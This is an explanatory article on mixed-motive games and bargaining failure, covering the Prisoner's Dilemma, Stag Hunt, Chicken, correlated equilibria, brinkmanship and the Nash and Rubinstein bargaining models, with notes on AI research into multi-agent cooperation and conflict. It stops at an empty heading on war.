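# Mixed-Motive Games and Bargaining Failure: How Rational Agents, Including AI Agents, End Up in Costly Conflict

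## What is a mixed-motive game?

A mixed-motive game is a situation in which two or more parties have interests that partly agree and partly clash. When two people haggle over a house, both want the sale to go through, but the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. Unions and employers are in a similar position, as are two states with a disputed border. The term comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics and economics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

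Mixed-motive games matter to students of conflict because the players often end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another available outcome. This can happen even when no one is stupid or malicious. Economists and political scientists have studied strikes, trade wars and wars as mixed-motive games. Since about 2020, a growing number of AI researchers have worried that AI systems acting for different people will also end up with outcomes that are worse for everyone involved.

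### The basic tools

A game has players, strategies and payoffs. The players make the choices, and they can be people, companies, states or computer programs. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do, and in the simplest games it is one of two moves. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about, including any concern for fairness or the other side's welfare.

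Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the example of two people who meet and must each choose to be friendly or aggressive without seeing the other's choice. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 friendly | Player 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

A best response is the strategy that pays a player most, given what it expects the other to do. Player 1 can find it by comparing payoffs within each column:

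| If player 1 expects player 2 to be | friendly pays | aggressive pays | so the best response is |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 50 | 40 | friendly |
| aggressive | 0 | 20 | aggressive |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes: both are friendly, or both are aggressive. Myerson argues that equilibria matter because if any other prediction were common knowledge, at least one player would want to act differently than predicted. This argument is powerful when a game has a single equilibrium, but it does not help in choosing among several.

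The equilibria so far are pure, meaning each player picks one move with certainty. Some games have no pure equilibrium. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) borrowed a scene from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains and cannot communicate, and each must choose whether to get off at the next station. Suppose Holmes wins if they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins if they get off at the same one, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1.

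| | Moriarty: next station | Moriarty: later station |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes: next station** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Holmes: later station** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

In every cell the loser would have done better by switching. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that the players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Here each player picks each station with probability one half. If Moriarty favoured one station even slightly, Holmes could do better by always picking the other.

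Myerson's game has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, in which each player is friendly with probability 2/3. Both moves then earn the other player the same average payoff, 33⅓. In mixed equilibria of two-by-two games generally, each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent between its two moves.

The last tool is a standard for judging outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome is better for one player and no worse for the rest. Applied to Myerson's game:

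| Outcome | Payoffs | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|
| both friendly | 50, 50 | yes |
| one friendly, one aggressive | 0, 40 or 40, 0 | no, both prefer 50, 50 |
| both aggressive | 20, 20 | no, both prefer 50, 50 |

Mutual aggression is still a Nash equilibrium. An outcome can be stable even though it is bad for the players, and most of the theory of conflict between rational players is about such outcomes.

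### Between pure coordination and pure conflict

In the train game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Game theorists call such games zero-sum, and chess is the usual example. To find the opposite case, the economist Schelling changed the prizes. If Holmes and Moriarty both win whenever they get off at the same station, no matter which, the game is one of pure coordination. They rank the outcomes the same way and can fail only by guessing wrong about each other. Schelling then changed the prizes again so that both still win only by meeting, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty wins more at the other. Each now needs the other but wants him to give way. Schelling called this a bargaining game or mixed-motive game. He added that "mixed" describes the relation between the players, who are both partners and competitors, so each player may still be clear about what it wants.

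He also offered a test for any two-player payoff table, which plots each outcome as a point with one player's payoff on each axis. In a zero-sum game, moving between points always raises one player's payoff and lowers the other's, while in pure coordination both payoffs rise or fall together. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of outcomes that the players rank the same way and at least one pair that they rank in opposite ways. Myerson's game is mixed-motive because both players prefer (50, 50) to (20, 20) but disagree about (40, 0) and (0, 40).

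Schelling considered pure conflict a special case that, even in war, would arise only if the aim were complete extermination. The Nobel Prize committee (2005) credits him with turning attention from zero-sum games to this mixture of common and conflicting interests. The idea was not obvious to everyone. In his preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had been Britain's defence minister. Strachey told him that before reading the book he had not grasped that a conflict could be non-zero-sum at its core. He had known that enemies can have common interests, but had assumed that one could separate these from the conflicting ones.

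Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) support Schelling's view in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* by counting possible games. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 games for two players with two moves each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player typically creates more common interest, since two of the three can usually gain by working together against the other. The count is little evidence of which games people actually meet, but Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare in the real world too.

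### Four small games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best known mixed-motive game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists. Each player can cooperate (C) or defect (D). These payoffs come from Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*:

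| Prisoner's Dilemma | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players have a common interest in getting 3, 3 rather than 1, 1, but their interests conflict over who exploits whom. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, cites the arms race as a prominent example. Both states would be better off disarmed, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds up. Talking is not enough to fix this, because a non-binding promise to cooperate doesn't reduce the gain from defecting.

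Myerson's game of friendly and aggressive greetings is a Stag Hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both players have the same favourite outcome, and neither gains by exploiting a friendly partner. Their interests conflict only when their moves don't match, because each would rather be the wary player than the friendly one.

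In a Stag Hunt, distrust can keep players from cooperating. Myerson imagines two islands whose people play this game in pairs every day. On one island everyone expects friendliness and gets a payoff of 50, and on the other everyone expects aggression and gets 20. People on both islands are equally rational and want the same things. Someone on the poorer island who tries to improve matters by being friendly drops from 20 to 0.

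Battle of the Sexes takes its name from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Schelling's last version of the train game has the same structure. With 2 for meeting at one's favourite station, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 for missing each other:

| Battle of the Sexes | Moriarty: next station | Moriarty: later station |
|---|---|---|
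| **Holmes: next station** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes: later station** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players want to meet, but they disagree about where. Meeting at either station is a pure equilibrium and is Pareto-efficient, so neither player has a reason to cheat once they have agreed on a place. The risk is miscoordination, where the players aim at different acceptable outcomes and get neither. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite station with probability 2/3. They then miss each other five times in nine and get an average payoff of 2/3 each, less than either would get by giving in.

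In Chicken two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve (C) or drive on (D). Leibo and colleagues use these numbers:

| Chicken | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both drivers want above all to avoid the crash at 0, 0, but each wants the other to yield. In the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other does not. There is also a mixed equilibrium. The danger is that both hold out for the 4 and crash, which is the outcome each likes least. *Evolutionary game theory and the rationalist behaviorist controversy* groups Chicken with Battle of the Sexes, which it calls the clash of wills, because both games have more than one rational solution. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single solution, which neither player likes.

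### When is a game a social dilemma?

Much of the research literature uses the term "social dilemma", which is usually defined by a list of inequalities between four payoffs. The definition applies to symmetric games, in which both players face the same choices and payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

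| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | R, R | S, T |
| **D** | T, S | P, P |

Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma when all of the following hold:

- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
- T > R or P > S, so there is some reason to defect. They call T > R greed and P > S fear.

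*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) gives the same list of inequalities, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states similar conditions for each player separately because players' payoffs may differ. Greed and fear also distinguish the games, since Chicken has only greed, Stag Hunt has only fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. In the table, a positive number means that the motive is present. The last row is the version of Chicken that Clifton uses.

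| Game | R | S | T | P | 2R against T + S | greed (T − R) | fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 > 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 50 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 100 > 40 | −10 | 20 |
| Chicken, crash at 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 > 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Chicken, crash at −10 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 | 0 = 0 | 1 | −9 |

The last row is awkward because Clifton lists the strict condition 2R > T + S but then offers, as a classic social dilemma, a Chicken game in which 2R = T + S. With those payoffs, each driver has the same expected payoff from tossing a coin over who swerves as from both swerving. In general, the condition holds only if greed is smaller than R − S, the amount a cooperator loses when the other side defects. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes the same limit for the Chicken payoffs in his experiments, where greed has to stay below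 1.

Other definitions avoid the problem by dropping the condition. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* requires only that R > P, that T > S, and that each player always prefers the other to cooperate. Every version of Chicken meets these requirements, but so does the "harmony game", in which nobody has a reason to defect and which most people would not call a dilemma.

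The choice of definition doesn't change how anyone should play Chicken, since the equilibria and the crash are the same. It does matter when a paper reports a result for "all social dilemmas", because the result may not cover the version of Chicken a reader has in mind. Battle of the Sexes is not a social dilemma under either definition. Suppose cooperating means going to the other player's favourite station. If both players cooperate, or both defect, they miss each other, so R and P are both 0 and R > P fails. Some mixed-motive games are therefore not social dilemmas, and bargaining, where the difficulty is *which* deal to make, has much in common with them.

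### Costly conflict without violence

Costly conflict is an outcome that is worse for every player than some other available outcome, whether or not the players fight or are hostile. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define conflict slightly more widely, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto-efficient. Their definition also covers cases where only one player could have gained and nobody would have lost.

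Two companies have been in a costly conflict if they spend millions on lawyers and then accept terms that both would have signed on the first day. The same is true of two countries that retaliate against each other's tariffs until both are poorer than when they started. Hammond and colleagues also count the exhaustion of a shared natural resource as costly conflict. Schelling's examples include strikes and price wars. He notes that a successful strike may be one that never takes place, because the union gets its raise by threatening to strike.

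War also fits the definition, as Clifton shows with a thought experiment that draws on the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. One of them would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost each side *c*. On average, war is worth *pd* − *c* to that country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to its rival. If both trusted a war simulator with the same odds, they could let a single run decide who gets the territory, which would be worth *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d* to them on average. If the territory is worth 100, the odds are 60 to 40 and war costs each side 20, fighting yields 40 and 20 while the simulator yields 60 and 40. Real states don't settle disputes this way, and the main suspected reasons are private information and the difficulty of making binding promises.

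Under this definition, a fight between enemies who want only each other's destruction is not a costly conflict, because there is no other outcome they would both prefer.

### Why AI researchers took these games up

For a long time, AI research on games was mostly about winning zero-sum ones, such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Dafoe and colleagues point to a technical attraction of such games. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategy that does best against the worst possible opponent is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it efficiently when the game is written out as a payoff table. Its guaranteed payoff holds against any opponent. In a mixed-motive game, by contrast, how well an equilibrium strategy does can depend on whether the other side is playing the matching one. Using a rough keyword sort, Dafoe and colleagues found that 10–15% of the multi-agent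 citations in machine-learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained pairs of agents in a simple video game called Gathering, where an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and can fire a beam that removes its rival for a while. Firing the beam earns no points. Agents trained where apples were scarce still became aggressive, more so than agents trained where apples were plentiful. When the researchers matched aggressive and peaceful agents against each other, the scores had the payoff structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

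The researchers also derived a two-by-two table from a hunting game called Wolfpack. But a change that encouraged cooperation in one of the two video games discouraged it in the other. This shows a limit of two-by-two tables, which capture incentives but leave out how players learn and carry out their strategies. Clifton adds that states in a crisis hold private information, negotiate over long periods and watch each other, all of which the table also omits.

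Two research agendas published in 2020 turned such work into a programme. Clifton's agenda, published in January by the Center on Long-Term Risk, is about catastrophic failures of cooperation between very powerful AI systems. He argues that the losses from failed bargaining may grow with the power of the bargainers, and that machines may differ from people in how well they can make binding commitments, modify themselves and model one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, published in December, is broader and more hopeful. Its goal is to build machines and tools that help people and other machines find joint gains, and its examples range from self-driving cars changing lanes to countries preparing for pandemics.

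AI agents were already trading financial assets by the time of the 2025 report, so Hammond and colleagues could write about risks from systems in use. They distinguish conflict from miscoordination, a term they use mainly for agents with the same goal, and from collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not. They also explain why alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its users want, does not eliminate conflict. If a buyer and a seller each send a perfectly loyal agent to negotiate the sale of a house, the agents will still disagree about the price.

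## How can two rational players crash in a game of Chicken?

Either driver in a game of Chicken could prevent the crash alone by swerving, and yet two rational drivers can still crash.

Chicken takes its name from a dare like the one in the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers race cars towards a cliff. According to the game-theory web page *Pop Culture*, the first to jump out is the chicken and gives up whatever they were quarrelling about. In the film, one boy goes over the edge because his sleeve catches in the car door. An article in the *New Statesman* uses this detail to show how easily the game can go wrong.

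In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), the philosopher Bertrand Russell described the version in which the cars drive straight at each other. He compared it to "brinkmanship", going to the edge of nuclear war to make the other side back down, a policy he attributed to US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Russell wrote that statesmen, unlike the boys who play Chicken, risk hundreds of millions of lives besides their own. He thought they might get away with it a few times, until both sides came to fear the shame of yielding more than they feared war.

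The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn also compared international crises to Chicken, but he thought states could not refuse to play. According to a July 1965 review of his book *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books, Kahn argued that a side desperate to settle without any risk would probably get a very bad bargain. He laid out a ladder of 44 steps from ordinary tension to all-out nuclear war, and put the Cuban missile crisis at only step 9. But he warned that war might be very likely in the end if states played Chicken "once too often".

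Biologists call Chicken the Hawk-Dove game. Animals of the same species usually fight without seriously injuring each other, and biologists often explained this restraint as good for the species. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used game theory and computer simulations to show that restraint also benefits the individual animal. This work led to a simple two-move game, the easiest version of Chicken to solve.

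### Solving the game

Suppose two players compete for a prize worth V = 4. Each can play Hawk, which means fighting for the prize (in Chicken, driving straight), or Dove, which means backing off (in Chicken, swerving). A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, and two Doves share it. Two Hawks fight, each with an even chance of winning the prize. The loser of the fight loses C = 6, so a fight is worth (V − C)/2 = −1 to each Hawk on average.

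| | Player 2 Hawk | Player 2 Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Hawk** | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| **Player 1 Dove** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

The best reply to a Hawk is to play Dove and get 0 rather than −1, and the best reply to a Dove is to play Hawk and get 4 rather than 2. So the game has two pure equilibria, each with one Hawk and one Dove. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which they are the Hawk, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other.

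To find the mixed equilibrium, let *p* be the probability that the other player plays Hawk. Then:

- Hawk pays −1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 − 5*p*.
- Dove pays 0 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*.

The two are equal when *p* = 2/3. In general, the same steps give *p* = V/C. If both players play Hawk with probability 2/3, they fight with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Each player's average payoff is 2 − 2 × 2/3 = 2/3, a third of the 2 that each would get from sharing. Sharing is not an equilibrium, though, because a player who expects the other to play Dove would rather play Hawk.

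In biology, the same result can arise without any animal randomising. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no mutant strategy can do better once the whole population uses it. They conclude that when the contestants are alike, the stable strategy is likely to be mixed. Hawks get more than Doves and become more common when they make up less than two-thirds of the population, and they get less than Doves above that share. The population can therefore settle at two-thirds Hawks even if each animal always does the same thing.

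### Why a worse crash can cost less on average

One might expect a more terrible crash to make the game more costly. In the mixed equilibrium the opposite is true. The two payoffs add up to V whenever the players avoid a fight, and to V − C when they don't. The expected joint loss is therefore the chance of a fight times its cost:

(V/C)² × C = V²/C

With V = 4 and C = 6 this is 16/6, or about 2.67. If C goes up, the players fight less often, and the drop in frequency more than makes up for the higher cost:

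| Cost of a fight, C | Chance that each plays Hawk | Chance of a fight | Expected joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 44% | 2.67 |
| 12 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 0.40 |
| 400 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.04 |

This calculation gives some reason to make conflict as terrible as possible, since people are more careful when more is at stake. But it depends on both players knowing C, suffering all the harm of a crash themselves and adjusting to it exactly, and small departures from these conditions can reverse the result.

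If players keep the habits they learned when C was 6, they still crash 44% of the time when C is 400, and the expected joint loss is about 178 instead of 0.04. Mistakes have a similar effect. If each player intends to yield but accidentally goes straight 5% of the time, they crash once in 400 encounters, regardless of C. The expected loss is 1 when C is 400 and 100 when C is 40,000, so a worse crash now does increase the expected loss.

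As Russell's point about statesmen implies, the players' caution depends on what they themselves stand to lose, so V²/C leaves out everyone else's losses. The shame he describes can also change the game. If the shame of yielding to a Hawk lowers a player's payoff by more than 1, yielding is worse than fighting. Hawk is then the better move whatever the other player does, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both fight every time.

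Even a small risk adds up if the players face it often, and the cumulative risk is the important one when nobody would survive a crash. At C = 40, the chance of a fight is 1% per encounter, but the chance of at least one fight in a hundred independent encounters is 63%.

There is also reason to doubt that people would behave this way. Each player's probabilities only have to keep the *other* player indifferent, so if a fight becomes worse for player 1 alone, then in the new equilibrium player 2 plays Hawk less often, while player 1 plays Hawk as often as before. Most people would expect player 1, who now has more to lose, to become more careful.

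### How the crash happens

In the mixed equilibrium, the players can crash without either having made a mistake. Both choose Hawk four times in nine, yet neither could do better on average by playing differently. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, interprets this equilibrium without assuming that either player chooses at random. In his interpretation, the probabilities describe how unsure each player is about what the other will do. Player 1 may have firmly decided to drive straight, as long as player 2 can't tell.

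Players can also crash because each thinks the other is likely enough to yield. In the example, Hawk is the better move for a player who thinks the other's chance of playing Dove is above 1/3. Suppose both players put that chance at 40%. Each then expects 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 from Hawk and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from Dove. Both therefore play Hawk and crash, even though each thought the other was more likely to fight than yield.

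This crash is not a Nash equilibrium, since either player would switch if it knew the other's move, but rationality alone doesn't rule it out. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) studies what follows if the players are rational, know that they are, know that they know it, and so on. Under this assumption, a player can choose any move it can defend with a consistent chain of beliefs about the other. In Chicken, that includes both moves. Player 1 can play Hawk because it expects player 2 to play Dove, and it can expect Dove because it thinks player 2 expects Hawk. Player 2 can reason the same way about player 1. If both do, they crash because each wrongly expects the other to play Dove.

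A crash can also happen because both players have committed themselves to driving straight. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, and the other driver will swerve if they see this in time. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can respond to what the other has done. More information or better reasoning would help players whose expectations clash, but it is too late to help once both have committed. Races to commit first are worrying because they can end this way.

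### A traffic light

Two drivers who reach a crossing at the same time are playing something close to Chicken, but a traffic light usually keeps them from crashing. Suppose the light shows green to one player, chosen at random with equal probability, and red to the other. The player who sees green plays Hawk, and the player who sees red plays Dove.

Neither player has a reason to disobey the light. A player with a green light knows that the other has a red one, so she gets 4 by going (Hawk) and would get only 2 by stopping (Dove). A player with a red light gets 0 by stopping and would get −1 by going. They never fight, and each gets an average of (4 + 0)/2 = 2, three times as much as in the mixed equilibrium.

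Aumann called such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. A device recommends a move to each player, and neither gains by departing from it as long as the other follows theirs, so the recommendations need no enforcement. It sometimes helps to keep each player's recommendation secret from the other. In the version of Chicken from Leibo and colleagues, where both drivers get 3 if both swerve, a public light gives each driver 2.5 on average. Now suppose the device chooses with equal probability between "both swerve", "only the first swerves" and "only the second swerves", and shows each driver only their own move. A driver told to swerve then thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving and going straight both give that driver 2 on average, so the driver has no reason to disobey. Under this arrangement, each driver gets an average of (3 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 2.67.

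Animals seem to use natural signals in a similar way. Funnel-web spiders fighting over a web shake it early on, revealing which is heavier, and the lighter one retreats. Researchers turned likely losers into winners by gluing small lead weights to the spiders' backs. Ownership can also work as a signal, if the owner plays Hawk and the intruder plays Dove. The reverse convention would be just as stable, and in one species of spider the occupant does leave when an intruder arrives.

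However, the light works only if both players see its signal, believe that the other sees it and will obey, and trust that nobody has tampered with it. They also have to agree on which light to use. A light that shows green to player 1 nine times in ten is just as stable as a fair one, but it gives player 1 an average payoff of 3.6 and player 2 only 0.4. Two states or companies may therefore end up fighting over which light to use instead of over the prize.

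A correlated equilibrium can also be bad for both players. Aumann proves that if it is common knowledge that the players are rational, and their beliefs differ only because they have different information, the outcome must be a correlated equilibrium. This rules out the certain crash between two players who each expect the other to yield, but it still allows frequent crashes. In the example, a device could recommend Hawk to both players half the time and to just one of them, chosen with equal probability, the other half. A player told to play Hawk thinks the other will fight with probability 2/3, which leaves the player indifferent and so willing to obey. The two then fight half the time, the most any correlated equilibrium of this game allows.

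### Moving first, and taking risks on purpose

The players can avoid a crash without a light if one of them can visibly move first. Suppose player 1 commits to Hawk and player 2 sees it. Player 2 now gets −1 from fighting and 0 from yielding, so player 2 yields and player 1 gets 4. Moving first helps in Chicken because player 2's best reply to Hawk is the opposite move, which is the one player 1 wants. In other games it can be a disadvantage. In the train game where Holmes wants to avoid Moriarty, whoever visibly picks a station first loses.

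For this to work, the first move must be irreversible, the other player must see it, and that player must still have time to yield. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it when the attack comes, so it deters nobody. The other player's yielding must also remove the danger. It does in Russell's version, where a driver who can't swerve is safe as long as the other driver swerves, but in the race towards the cliff, a driver who can't get out dies whatever the other does.

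States usually can't commit to nuclear war as simply as this. A threat to start one if the other side doesn't yield is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be a disaster for both. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling proposed a threat that leaves something to chance. A state can create a situation, such as a naval blockade or troops facing each other at close range, in which war might start even though neither side decides to start it. Brinkmanship, in the strict sense, means deliberately giving up some control over the outcome in this way.

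The Hawk-Dove payoffs show why a small risk of a fight can be enough to make a player yield. Suppose that if player 2 defies player 1, they fight with probability *q*, and otherwise player 1 backs down and player 2 takes the prize. With C = 6, player 2 gets −1 × *q* + 4 × (1 − *q*) from defiance and 0 from yielding, so it yields only if *q* is above 80%. With C = 400, each side loses 198 on average in a fight, and a 2% risk is enough to make player 2 yield. Brinkmanship is therefore easier to use when war would be worse, because the threatening side needs to create less risk.

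But both sides can do this. Kahn called escalation a "competition in risk-taking", in which each side raises the danger and hopes the other will find it too high first. And neither side can set *q* precisely. In a statement collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn admitted that no one really knows the probability that things will go wrong.

### Simulated drivers in Chicken

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates Chicken between agents meant to represent AI systems and agents meant to represent people. Each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves nine times in ten, so they crash in 1% of rounds.

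The study had no human participants and no language models. It used three kinds of simple program:

- The "AI" uses Q-learning, in which an agent keeps updating its estimate of what each move pays and mostly picks the one with the higher estimate.
- The "learning human" also uses Q-learning, but it evaluates its options by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and small probabilities count for more than they should.
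- The "aware human" shares these attitudes to gains and losses but learns nothing. It knows the payoff table and works out its move from that.

The researchers ran every pairing for 50,000 rounds. In one condition the agents had no memory, and in the other the learners could base their choice on the previous two rounds. The researchers also varied the reference point from which the simulated humans measured gains and losses, basing it on an agent's own recent payoffs, its opponent's recent payoffs, or the payoff it expected.

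Two aware humans crashed in every round, under all three reference points. They crashed because an aware human assumes, for each of its own moves, that the other driver will make the best reply. If it swerves, it expects the other to go straight, which gives it −1. If it goes straight, it expects the other to swerve, which gives it 1, so it goes straight. This reasoning is sound for a player who visibly moves first, but here both players use it while moving at the same time. Loss aversion plays no part, since anyone would prefer 1 to −1. Neither player learns from the crashes, so both made the same choice throughout the 50,000 rounds.

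The same stubbornness worked against the learners, which adapted to an opponent that never swerved and left the aware human with the better outcome. But the player that did best against learners did worst when matched with another like itself, so how well a strategy does in Chicken depends heavily on the opponent.

The results for the learners are harder to interpret. Most pairs without memory settled near a pure equilibrium. The learning human did better than the AI under two of the three reference points, but Waldner and colleagues write that it struggled in these games and often mixed its moves. They see no clear advantage for the AI.

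With a memory of two rounds, some pairs settled into pure strategies and others swerved around 80% or 60% of the time. If two drivers who each swerve 60% of the time chose independently, they would crash in 16% of rounds and lose an average of 1.6 each. Yet under two of the three reference points, the average payoffs between learners were close to 0, so they must have rarely crashed. Where such pairs mixed their moves, they had probably learned to use their shared history to coordinate who would swerve, although the researchers do not test this.

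It is unclear how much loss aversion contributes to these results. In the games with memory, prospect theory changed the learning human's choice more than 7% of the time in some pairings, but the runs with the most changes were not the ones with unexpected mixing. The learning human also differs from the AI in that it tracks what its opponent tends to do. Separating the two effects would require a learner that tracks its opponent but weighs gains and losses equally, which the study did not include.

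## Why is fighting a puzzle when a deal would leave both sides better off?

Unlike the drivers in a game of Chicken, who have to choose without negotiating, states, companies and unions can usually negotiate, sometimes for years. Both sides lose something in a fight, so there should be a deal that both prefer to fighting, and it is hard to see why rational negotiators would fail to reach it.

### Dividing the gains from a deal

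Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described a negotiation by its feasible set and its disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs the two parties could reach by agreeing. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get if bargaining fails. Because a deal needs both parties' consent, either one can bring about disagreement by refusing.

Suppose a homeowner won't sell for less than $300,000 and a buyer won't pay more than $340,000. These are their reservation values, the least favourable terms each will accept. The prices in between form the bargaining range. A sale at any of these prices creates a joint gain of $40,000, but the parties disagree about how to share it.

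The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. For the house this is $320,000, where each gains $20,000. Nash derived the rule from four conditions:

- No other available deal is better for both parties.
- If the parties are in symmetric positions, they gain equally.
- The units of the payoffs don't matter, so doubling all of one party's numbers leaves the deal the same.
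- If some deals become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the parties still choose it.

He proved that only the product rule meets all four. The last condition is the controversial one, and *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with another: if new deals become possible and the best the other party could hope for stays the same, a party should not end up worse off. This leads to a different solution, in which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain in any deal the other would still accept.

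The two solutions agree about the house but not about every case. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives a more lopsided example in which they differ. The European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate over the tariff *t* that the country will charge on EU goods, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the talks fail, both get 0. If they reach a deal, the EU's payoff is 1 − *t* and the country's is √*t*. The square root makes the country risk-averse, so it prefers a guaranteed tariff of 1/2 to a coin toss between 0 and 1.

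- **Nash:** (1 − *t*)√*t* is largest at *t* = 1/3. The EU gets 0.67 and the country gets 0.58.
- **Kalai-Smorodinsky:** each party could get at most 1, so their payoffs must be equal. Solving 1 − *t* = √*t* gives *t* ≈ 0.38, and each gets 0.62.

If the country were indifferent to risk, with a payoff of *t*, both solutions would give a tariff of 1/2. Its risk aversion therefore leads to a lower tariff under either solution, which gives it a reason to hide how much it fears failure.

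Suppose an outside rule forbids tariffs below 0.2. The Nash solution stays at 1/3, because nobody was going to choose such a low tariff. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution rises to about 0.46, because the EU can now hope for at most 0.8. Both solutions are defensible, but if the EU insists on the Nash solution and the country on the Kalai-Smorodinsky one, they cannot both get what they consider fair.

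Neither solution can explain a fight, since both rest on the assumption that the parties reach an efficient deal.

### Why wait?

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein derived efficiency from the way people haggle instead of assuming it. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains his model with two players dividing a dollar. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or waits one round and makes a counter-offer. They can go on forever, but both are impatient, so a dollar in the next round is worth only δ dollars now, where δ is less than 1.

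If players could bind themselves to hold out for a certain share, any split could be an equilibrium. Rubinstein allowed only threats that a player would want to carry out when the time came. Let *x* be the share that the proposer gets. A player who refuses an offer proposes in the next round and gets *x* then, which is worth δ*x* now. So the current proposer offers δ*x*, the other player accepts, and the proposer keeps *x* = 1 − δ*x*. This gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 53 cents of a dollar and the responder gets 47.

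Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium of this kind, so the players agree immediately. How much each player would lose by waiting determines how they split the dollar, although neither ever waits. If δ is 0.9 for the proposer but 0.8 for the responder, the more patient proposer gets 71 cents. As both become very patient, the result approaches the Nash solution.

This is a strong reason to expect fully informed bargainers to settle without a fight, but it depends on how delay hurts them. If each player instead loses the same fixed amount per round, and that amount is at most a third of the prize, there are many equilibria, including some where the players refuse offers and waste time before agreeing. Binmore and colleagues therefore doubt that rational players with full information always reach an efficient outcome.

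### The bargaining range in war

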